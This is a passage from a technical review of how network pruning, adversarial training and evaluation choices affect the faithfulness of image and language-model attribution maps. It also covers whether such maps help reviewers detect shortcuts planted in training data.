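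A map that narrows to part of the object could produce this combination. Suppose the object and the background each cover four pixels. A map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the object and zeros elsewhere has a perfect localisation score of 100. If the two smallest values drop to zero, half of the object's pixels tie with the background and the score falls to 75, although the peak is still on the object and no background pixel is highlighted. Measuring map sparsity would show whether this happened in Park and colleagues' networks. If it did, the same change would worsen their score but improve the Gini index.

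Narrowing can't fully explain the results on the smaller Pascal VOC dataset. When Park and colleagues removed 97% of the weights in 16 rounds, the peak score fell from 80.2% to 75.4%, meaning the highest value landed off the object more often. They counted only images that each network classified correctly, although average precision, their measure of accuracy on this dataset, also fell from 91.8 to 87.4. With the extra term, the peak score was 79.3% and average precision was 90.0.

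The extra term trains the network to reproduce the original Grad-CAM maps, so similarity to those maps is weak evidence that the remedy works. A better check is whether other attribution methods improve too. Park and colleagues tested this on a small VGG-16 trained to imitate the full one, a kind of compression called distillation. Matching the Grad-CAM maps also improved the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers. The peak score of these maps rose from 53.4% to 64.1%, close to the full network's 65.5%. The extra term therefore seems to change more than the appearance of the Grad-CAM maps.

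Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, found that removing only the least important neurons could dramatically corrupt explanations while barely changing predictive performance. Most popular attribution methods were vulnerable. According to Suwal and colleagues, the pruned networks were not fine-tuned, so removing the neurons was the only cause of the change.

Two networks can have similar outputs but very different gradients. For example, the functions $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(500x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the gradient of $F$ is always 1, while that of $G$ varies between −4 and 6. If removing neurons adds or removes small, rapid oscillations like these, the Vanilla Gradient map can change completely while nearly every prediction stays the same. Each map would still be correct for its own network.

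### When a changed map is correct

Tan judges the pruned network's map by comparing it with the original network's map, and Park and colleagues partly do the same. This assumes that the two networks still work the same way. In the two-layer example, pruning changed the map from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The cosine similarity between the two maps is only 0.71, but the new map gives the pruned network's slope exactly, so an unchanged map would have been wrong.

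Khalid and colleagues compared the top 20% of pixels in the original and pruned networks' maps. In the same networks, they separately tested faithfulness, or whether the highlighted regions mattered to the pruned network. With GraSP, the maps moved away from the original ones as soon as pruning began, while faithfulness stayed fairly steady. The pruned networks apparently used different parts of the image than the original networks did, and their maps reflected this.

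Attribution maps can also be informative when pruning has changed a network's predictions. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, that the unpruned ResNet-50 misclassified as a sturgeon. As pruning progressed, the prediction changed to a chameleon and then to a Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly highlighted the fish's scales and the pattern of a net. If the pruned network predicted reptiles because the scales and netting resembled reptile skin, the new maps correctly showed the source of its error. They would still be rated as worse if judged by their similarity to the original map.

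Agreement with the original map is still the right standard for some purposes. If a developer has tested a full-sized network and wants the results to apply to the compressed version, both networks need to use the same input features. A changed map suggests that they may not, even if it describes the compressed network perfectly.

### Why the studies disagree

After pruning, attributions tend to stay faithful to the pruned network's behaviour more than they stay similar to the original network's attributions. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested networks that use the same image to label every pixel with an object class and to estimate its distance from the camera and the direction its surface faces. They adapted Grad-CAM to the last two tasks by sorting the predictions into ranges and explaining each range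 as if it were a class. To measure faithfulness, they masked image regions in order of attribution and recorded how much the output changed.

Faithfulness was roughly stable up to 75% weight sparsity for distance and up to 90% for surface direction. With structured pruning, it tended to fall at the highest levels, where the networks also performed worse. Demetriou and colleagues argue that this limits the practical risk, because nobody would use networks that perform so badly. Park and colleagues' ImageNet result complicates this argument, because localisation fell at 60% pruning with hardly any loss of accuracy. The two findings are still compatible, because a map can remain faithful to the network while covering less of the object.

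The amount of pruning explains another part of the disagreement. Most of the reported improvements occur when 10% to 30% of the weights are removed, while Park and colleagues' lightest unstructured pruning on ImageNet removed 60%. The effect of removing a given percentage also depends on the network and task. A ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes probably has more capacity to spare than a VGG-16 that distinguishes a thousand.

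Structured pruning seems to damage attribution maps more than unstructured pruning does, but neither study that compares them isolates the cause. Demetriou and colleagues used a different pruning method for each architecture. On Pascal VOC, Park and colleagues' structured network had a localisation score of 80.0 with 3.27 million parameters, while their unstructured network scored 84.1 with only 0.53 million. But they removed the channels all at once and the individual weights in 16 rounds, with fine-tuning in between. The structured network also had lower average precision (83.8 compared with 87.4), which could explain its worse maps.

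### Rare classes and forgotten examples

An average over many images can hide large changes in a few of them. According to Khalid and colleagues, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning harms some classes disproportionately while overall performance stays about the same. Holste and colleagues later reported the same for rare diseases in chest X-rays, but they studied only one pruning method and didn't examine attribution maps.

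Khalid and colleagues extended this work to four pruning methods and to attribution maps. In the chest X-ray data, the most common label has 44,625 training images and the rarest has 88. With all four methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rarer conditions. The stability and faithfulness of the maps depended mainly on the pruning method and did not differ consistently between common and rare conditions.

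The evidence on rare conditions is limited, however, because the map scores come from samples of 500 images that preserve class frequencies. The rarest condition in the chest X-ray test set appears in 55 of 21,081 images, so a sample would include about one image with it. Sampling equal numbers of images per class would give more reliable evidence.

Comparisons that use only correctly classified images may also make attribution maps look better preserved than they are. When pruning makes a network misclassify an image it used to get right, that image drops out of the comparison, leaving the images on which the network's behaviour changed least. Scoring the newly misclassified images separately would avoid this, and might show what the pruned network relies on when it misclassifies them.

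### Pruned language models

Faithfulness scores for language models can be unstable after pruning. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) pruned five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by removing up to 16 attention layers, which combine information from different words. They started with the layers that changed their input least, then tested the models on eight datasets of question answering, sentiment analysis and logical inference.

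They computed LIME and Kernel SHAP attributions for 200 examples per dataset and scored them with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They define sufficiency with the opposite sign from Hsia and colleagues, so lower values are better. The table shows the LIME results for Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
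|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

In Llama-3, removing one layer made the attributions look far less faithful, and removing three more reversed most of that drop, while accuracy barely changed. A gradual loss of information in the model can't explain this pattern, but Llama-3 was unusually erratic. On the same dataset, Qwen-3 4B declined more steadily, from 0.476 to 0.164 in comprehensiveness and from 0.851 to 0.537 in accuracy. Across models and datasets, comprehensiveness usually fell with pruning, but its changes often didn't match those in accuracy.

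Tropeano and colleagues suggest that lower confidence, which limits how high comprehensiveness can go, may explain part of the decline. Their comparison with human annotations supports this caution. Four annotators marked the relevant words in a small set of examples, and the overlap between their choices and the attributions changed little with pruning, although the faithfulness scores varied widely. This suggests that the ranking of the words changed less than the scores did, though it doesn't prove that the attributions stayed faithful.

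These results apply to removing whole layers. Tropeano and colleagues point out that removing individual weights could have different effects. Removing weights would leave every layer in place, so the model might respond less abruptly.

### Networks that are both pruned and adversarially trained

Developers who need a small, robust network can combine pruning with adversarial training. *Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for doing this and compares their accuracy and robustness. Most of the methods that prune after training use adversarial training both before pruning and during fine-tuning, so the penalty on the gradient still applies while the remaining weights adjust.

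The effects of pruning and adversarial training on attribution maps may not be additive. Suppose that pruning raises a standard network's Gini index from 0.50 to 0.55, and adversarial training raises it from 0.50 to 0.70. If pruning works by removing weak, redundant features, adversarial training may already have removed most of them, and a network with both might reach only 0.71. If the two procedures act on different parts of the network, their effects could add, giving 0.75. Distinguishing these cases requires several networks of each of four kinds: standard and adversarially trained, each with and without pruning.

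## Standard training, adversarial training and pruning compared on traffic signs

Most studies test either adversarial training or pruning. In *Smaller is Better* (September 2025), Suwal and colleagues compared both with standard training on traffic signs and concluded that practitioners should prioritise pruning to get better explanations, but their measurements give this advice limited support. Pruning left the sparsity of the attribution maps about the same or lowered it, and the removal test clearly favoured pruning on only one of the two datasets. Even on that dataset, the pruned networks may have scored well because they cope badly with missing pixels.

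### Eleven versions of each network

The photographs come from two collections, LISA and GTSRB. LISA has 7,855 annotated American signs of 47 types, and the smallest sign is 6 by 6 pixels. GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of 43 types of German sign. Suwal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on each collection and a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on LISA. For each of these three combinations of network and collection, they compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one and nine pruned ones.

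Adversarial training used projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a budget of 0.01, and LISA models were also trained with a budget of 0.1. The paper doesn't state the norm, which affects how sparse the maps should become. It reports accuracy only on unmodified images, so readers can't tell how robust the networks were.

Suwal and colleagues made the nine pruned networks by applying each of three types of pruning before training, after training, and after training with 50 further epochs of fine-tuning. Unstructured pruning removed 19% of the weights and global pruning removed 20%. Layered structured pruning removed 10% of each layer except the last, a lower share because it reduced accuracy more. The table shows the networks' accuracy in per cent, with a range where one entry covers all three types of pruning.

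| Setting | Standard | Adversarial | Pruned before training | Pruned after, fine-tuned | Pruned after, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, VGG-16 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 91.3–94.5 | 94.9–95.4 | 93.8–94.8 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.9 or 99.2 | 99.2 or 98.6 | 94.4–99.5 | 98.1–99.9 | 96.9–99.9 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 98.3 | 84.2 | 95.1–97.1 | 96.8–99.4 | 89.1–97.9 |

Suwal and colleagues report two accuracies for the standard network on GTSRB, 99.9% alongside the networks pruned before training and 99.2% alongside those pruned afterwards. They also report two for the adversarially trained network. Either they trained these networks twice or one set of figures is wrong. The starting accuracy matters because two of the networks pruned without fine-tuning reached 99.9%, which would be a surprising gain from 99.2% but no change from 99.9%.

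### Sparsity hardly changed

Suwal and colleagues report the Gini index only as a difference from the standard network's. The next table gives the range of these differences over Vanilla Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Positive differences mean sparser maps.

| Setting | Adversarial, budget 0.01 | Unstructured or global, before training | Layered, before training | Any pruning after training |
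|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, VGG-16 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.25 to −0.21 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | +0.01 to +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.00 to +0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 to +0.03 |

Pruning after training changed almost nothing. Layered pruning before training had the one large effect, but in the wrong direction, as it made the VGG-16's maps on LISA much less sparse. The same procedure had little effect on GTSRB or on the ResNet, and this network was also the least accurate VGG-16 on LISA, so it may simply have trained badly.

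Adversarial training lowered the index on LISA and raised it slightly on GTSRB. Suwal and colleagues suggest that it fails to make maps sparser on traffic signs because the images are small. This is hard to reconcile with the clear gains that both Chalasani and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are also tiny. The small budget isn't an obvious explanation either, since Chalasani and colleagues used an even smaller one on CIFAR-10.

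With a budget of 0.1, the Gini index on LISA was still 0.01 to 0.03 below the standard network's, and accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. These Gini values are captioned as the ResNet's but almost certainly belong to the VGG-16, because the pruning results printed beside them match the VGG-16's exactly.

Suwal and colleagues acknowledge that pruning brought no real gain in sparsity, but they argue that the Gini index doesn't capture an improvement people can see. On a pedestrian sign, for example, the pruned networks' maps trace the outline of the human figure, while the standard network's map looks noisy. In their view, pruning makes the network select more relevant features without concentrating the total attribution on fewer pixels.

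This could be true, because the Gini index does not depend on where the attributions are. Shuffling the pixels of a map that traces a figure would turn it into speckle and leave the index unchanged. But then the evidence for the improvement is a handful of pictures that the researchers judged themselves, and they had introduced the numerical scores because visual judgement is open to bias. They could have outlined the figure on each sign and measured what share of the attribution falls on it, and they could have had volunteers rate the maps without telling them which network produced each one.

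The argument also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. If pruning made a network rely on fewer features, we would expect its attributions to concentrate on at least slightly fewer pixels.

### The removal test

The case for pruning therefore depends mostly on ROAD, where a faster fall in accuracy is taken to mean the map is more faithful. On LISA with VGG-16, most pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the standard and adversarially trained ones. With Vanilla Gradient, every pruned network did so except the one with layered pruning before training, and the difference was clearest over the first 40% of pixels removed. The globally pruned and fine-tuned network lost accuracy fastest with Integrated Gradients, as did the three networks pruned before training with SmoothGrad.

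On GTSRB, the pruned networks lost their advantage. Under Vanilla Gradient, their curves overlapped with the standard network's, and only the adversarially trained network did worse. Suwal and colleagues describe the results for the other two methods as consistent with this. They still conclude that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability" and that maps from standard networks are consistently less faithful.

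The SmoothGrad result on LISA also fits poorly with Suwal and colleagues' explanation that the standard network's curve declined slowly because its maps were noisy and unfocused. The three networks with the steepest curves had the three least sparse sets of maps, with sparsity 0.05, 0.06 and 0.21 below the standard network's. By the researchers' own measure, the standard network's maps were more focused than those of these three networks.

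If pruning before training produced smoother maps, that could partly explain the steeper curves, since blurring a map tends to improve its ROAD score. Song and colleagues measured total variation, which is how much neighbouring values differ, within the removal masks of various attribution methods. In ROAR tests on three datasets, it accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variance in the accuracy that remained after removal, with smoother masks scoring better. They recommend reporting total variation next to the score.

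### Two readings of a flat curve

The most striking result came from the standard ResNet trained on LISA, whose accuracy hardly fell as the pixels ranked highest by either Vanilla Gradient or Integrated Gradients were removed. Suwal and colleagues conclude that the maps were unfaithful because they highlighted pixels that weren't needed for classification.

The same curve could come from a network that tolerates missing pixels. A stop sign has a distinctive colour, shape and word, and a network that can use any of them will still recognise the sign after losing one or two. Its attribution map might rank the pixels perfectly and still produce a flat curve, as in the earlier example of a model that needs only one of its four features.

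ROAD can flatten the curve further because it fills gaps from the neighbouring pixels. If a black symbol of 3 by 3 pixels on a white sign loses only its centre pixel, the fill restores that pixel from its black neighbours, apart from a little added noise. If all nine pixels are missing, the fill is computed from the surrounding white pixels and the symbol disappears. Following a speckled map therefore removes isolated pixels, which the fill can largely restore, while following a map that traces the symbol erases it. So the standard network may have lost less of each image than the pruned networks did, even when the same number of pixels was removed.

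The steep curves are open to the same doubt. They may show that the pruned networks' maps highlight the important pixels, or that pruning made the networks fragile. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* provides some independent evidence of fragility. Its pruned ImageNet networks lost more accuracy on corrupted images than unpruned ones did, and Gaussian noise was among the corruptions that consistently did the most damage. ROAD adds Gaussian noise to every pixel it fills. The effect may be smaller at the 10 to 20% weight sparsity of the traffic-sign networks, but any such weakness would look like faithfulness in ROAD's results.

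The accuracy figures also support this, with some exceptions. On LISA with VGG-16, the pruned networks were 2.2 to 6.3 points less accurate than the standard one, and most had steeper curves. Raising the adversarial budget to 0.1 lowered VGG-16's accuracy and steepened its curve. The adversarially trained ResNet was only 84.2% accurate, and its curve under Vanilla Gradient fell fastest of all until half the pixels had been removed. On GTSRB, where the standard network and most of the pruned ones were above 98% accuracy, the curves overlapped. A less accurate network probably has more predictions close to the boundary between two classes, and these flip early regardless of how good the attribution map is.

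The best result for pruning doesn't fit this pattern. The ResNet with layered pruning and fine-tuning was the most accurate network on LISA, at 99.4%, and with Integrated Gradients its accuracy fell most sharply once many pixels were missing. Low accuracy can't explain that drop, but a difference in how well the network tolerates missing pixels still could.

### The control that would decide

The two readings can be separated by removing random pixels from the same images, filling them in the same way and recording each network's accuracy. The table gives invented figures for two networks with 40% of the pixels removed. The first row is the same for all three possible outcomes of the random test, which are shown in the other rows.

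| Pixels removed | Standard (%) | Pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 95 | 70 |
| Random, outcome A | 96 | 72 |
| Random, outcome B | 96 | 92 |
| Random, outcome C | 75 | 92 |

In outcome A, the pruned network loses almost as much accuracy from random removal as from targeted removal, so its steep curve mainly reflects fragility. In outcome B, targeted removal does far more damage than random removal, good evidence that the pruned network's map identifies pixels that matter. Neither outcome shows that the standard network's map is wrong, because in both the standard network tolerates losing any 40% of its pixels. The tester would have to remove more pixels to learn anything about that map. Only outcome C supports Suwal and colleagues' interpretation of the flat curve, because there the standard network relies on many of its pixels and its map ranks the wrong ones highest.

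As in the checklist for a fair comparison, the random map should be as smooth as the real one. Another check is to remove the lowest-ranked pixels first and compare the resulting accuracy curve with the curve for removing the highest-ranked pixels first, using the same network. If the map is informative, accuracy should stay higher when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first.

Suwal and colleagues removed pixels only from the highest-ranked down, and their text and captions mention no curve for removing pixels at random. Nielsen and colleagues had already used this random control, and it changed the meaning of their results by revealing two facts that a ranking of their six methods alone would have hidden. Grad-CAM was the only method to beat random pixels in their Insertion test and the only one to do worse than random in their Deletion test.

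ROAD is fast enough that running time is not an obstacle. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, needed about 33 seconds to run it for one attribution method on CIFAR-10, compared with more than an hour for ROAR. A random curve doesn't require computing an attribution map.

This control is still needed despite Rong and colleagues' own tests of ROAD, which checked whether it ranks eight attribution methods consistently. With a fixed fill colour, the method rankings from removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the lowest-ranked first had a correlation of about 0. ROAD's fill raised this to about 0.6. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. These results support using ROAD to choose an attribution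 method, but they don't establish that a steeper curve on one network than on another means a more faithful map.

### Gradient norms, seeds and accuracy

Suwal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better maps, which is that pruning lowers the norm of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla f_{\text{pruned}}(x)\|_2 < \|\nabla f_{\text{standard}}(x)\|_2$$

They neither prove this nor report measuring it. The inequality doesn't always hold. In the two-input network, for example, pruning increased the gradient from 1 to 1.41. They could easily have checked the inequality on the traffic-sign networks, because they had already computed every gradient involved when they ran Vanilla Gradient.

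Even if the inequality held, it wouldn't make the maps more faithful, since halving the logits also lowers the gradient norm. Suwal and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training reduces this norm, yet the adversarially trained networks had the lowest faithfulness on GTSRB.

Of the other items on the checklist, repeated training runs matter most here. Suwal and colleagues mention no repeated seeds and give no spread for any result. Most of their Gini differences are 0.03 or less, and a second standard network might differ from the first by that much. They also did not try to match accuracy. The fine-tuned networks trained for 50 more epochs than the standard network, so any improvement in their maps may come from the extra training.

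For a developer of vehicle software, the loss of accuracy may matter more than the maps. The best pruned VGG-16 on LISA misclassified 4.6% of the signs, nearly twice the standard network's 2.4%. On GTSRB, unstructured and global pruning after training did not reduce accuracy, but they brought no measured improvement in the maps. The ResNet results are more encouraging because two fine-tuned pruned networks were more accurate than the standard one. These results are the most worth repeating, with a random-removal curve and several seeds.

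Suwal and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and no independent replication or published reply appears to have followed. The closest thing to a second test is the same group's ImageNette study, which also found higher ROAD scores after pruning. Unlike the traffic-sign study, it found sparser maps as well.

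## Whether attributions reveal a model's faults

A removal test measures how well a map ranks features on average, but a safety reviewer needs to know whether the map reveals a particular fault. Suppose a classifier recognises stop signs by a sticker that happened to appear in many of the training images. The map may not show the sticker, and even if it does, the reviewer may not notice it or may draw the wrong conclusion.

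### Identical predictions, different maps

A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $e^{g(x)}$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

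The gradient of each logit does change:

$$\nabla \big(f_i(x) + g(x)\big) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

A classifier with two classes and the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$ has the Vanilla Gradient map $(1, 0)$ for the first class. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes the map to $(1, 5)$, so the second feature looks five times as important as the first, although it has no influence on any probability.

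A standard and a pruned network can make the same predictions with the same confidence but compute different logits. Their logit attribution maps can then differ without contradicting implementation invariance, because each map is correct for its own network's logits. But a reviewer usually cares about the decision, and a difference between these maps doesn't show that the networks base their predictions on different evidence.

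The remedy is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels, such as the loss, the probability or the gap between two logits. Etmann and colleagues used the gap, which has the advantage that its gradient doesn't shrink towards zero when the network is very confident. The choice of quantity also affects how well attribution methods perform. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which plants triggers in networks so that the correct attribution is known, found that methods like Integrated Gradients did better on logits and methods like Grad-CAM did better on probabilities.

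Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that removal tests record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. The in-domain single-deletion score instead ranks patches by the drop in the correct class's logit. If $g$ depends on a patch, deleting that patch changes the logit, so a map that highlights the patch can score well even if the patch has no effect on the decision.

It is puzzling that logit gradients usually resemble the object, since they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained a ResNet-18 to improve this implicit model, the network's gradient maps improved, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect. If so, a robust network's map may trace a dog partly because the logits encode what dogs look like,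 and not because the classification depends on every highlighted pixel.

Integrated Gradients has a further problem with its baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit networks with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their maps differed when the baseline was zero, because zero is black in the first range and white in the second. Using a black image as the baseline for both networks removed the difference.

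### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot establish

A reviewer who sees a watermark on an X-ray wants to know whether changing the watermark would change the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attributions with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can't answer such questions in general. Completeness is already familiar from Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

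A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. With input $x = 1$ and baseline 0, the attribution must equal $F(1) - F(0)$ by completeness, whatever $F$ does between 0 and 1.

| Function | Near $x = 1$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| $F(x) = x$ | Rises | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with slope −1 | Falls | 1 |
| Falls from 0 to −1 at $x = 0.5$, then rises with slope 2 | Rises steeply | 0 |
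| $F(x) = 0$ | Flat | 0 |

A positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. Then, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. Any test that relies only on the attribution must satisfy

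$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that has the fault and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, and no test of this kind offers a better trade-off.

Both quantities are worst cases over all models in the class, so attributions might still work on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether a feature's attribution could predict which way the output would move as the feature changed, and whether it could predict if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly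 beat guessing.

The image result is weaker evidence against attributions than it seems, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. A watermark covers many pixels, and a map could highlight the right region even if its values for every pixel inside it were wrong. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't test them.

Vanilla Gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, but removing a watermark is not a small change.

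Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input. If the reviewer tries $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$, the test detects a response of size $\varepsilon$ with

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never flags a feature that the model ignores. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels that vary independently it is roughly 20,000 evaluations. A smaller $L$ shortens the search, so robust networks should be easier to check this way, provided that someone can establish their $L$.

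A reviewer who already suspects that the model relies on the watermark can treat it as one feature and compare the predictions with and without it. An attribution map is supposed to help with the harder problem of knowing what to suspect.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map can reveal what a network has learned only if the map depends on the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomising a trained network's weights one layer after another, starting from the output, and comparing the new maps with the originals. Vanilla Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised, so they can't help anyone debug the network.

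The signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their absolute values still traced the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The method scales each attribution by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the object's shape remains visible even when the gradient means little.

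In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Their Integrated Gradients maps still showed recognisable digits, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

Whether a method passes these checks also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop and Vanilla Gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. But passing is a low standard for a safety review, because it only requires a method to distinguish a trained network from a random one. The reviewer has to tell whether a well-trained network is sound or has learned a shortcut.

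### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Researchers create a fault with a known location by adding a misleading signal to the training images of one class. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network identified them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the misleading signal.

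Most attribution methods revealed the model's reliance on the background. Their maps had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, though, and the overall conclusion that the methods can diagnose this fault leaves out that exception. None of the methods exposed wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label.

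In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the reviewer, unlike the tester in these experiments, doesn't know where to look. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on the added signal without using an attribution map, they put the signal in images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked to the signal. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

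The table gives the structural similarities for hand X-rays with the tag. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Vanilla Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
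| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but also when the network ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. For dog breeds, the gap between the two networks shrank to between 0.02 and 0.07 with three of the methods. With Vanilla Gradient the gap reversed, and the normal network's map matched the tag better (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). *Feature salience* (2026), which experimented with watermarks and lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

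The third row represents a reviewer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this reviewer, but by their rule of thumb, three of the four methods produce clearly different maps for the faulty and the normal network. The difference doesn't identify a hospital tag as the cause, though, and the table gives no similarity for two normal networks trained with different seeds, whose maps might differ as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such differences and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. But it compares faulty networks with normal ones, and a reviewer rarely has a normal network for comparison.

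No method reliably revealed the model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the testers knew about the blur. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, and blurring the background doesn't change its location.

In a more recent test, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a network on images with a marker and recorded where each attribution map peaked. On marked images, the peak fell on the marker 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell on the marker's usual place 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. An empty corner can be highlighted this way only if the marker always appears in that corner. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), Grad-CAM could not show why a network with a planted shortcut had misclassified a test image, because the misleading patch appeared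 only in the training images.

The textbook's own figures suggest that accuracy can reveal a shortcut, although the textbook also concludes that only maps can. The faulty network's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. However, accuracy can't suggest which marker to remove.

### Whether people notice

Even when a map shows the fault, people may not act on it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With Vanilla Gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because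 its predictions were visibly wrong.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) recreated the wrong-label case with a trained network in place of the human participants. When the network received the prediction, it detected the fault with more than 95% accuracy, so the attribution map could improve accuracy very little.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned some participants, but not others, about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation, where 5 means "definitely".

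| Aid | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
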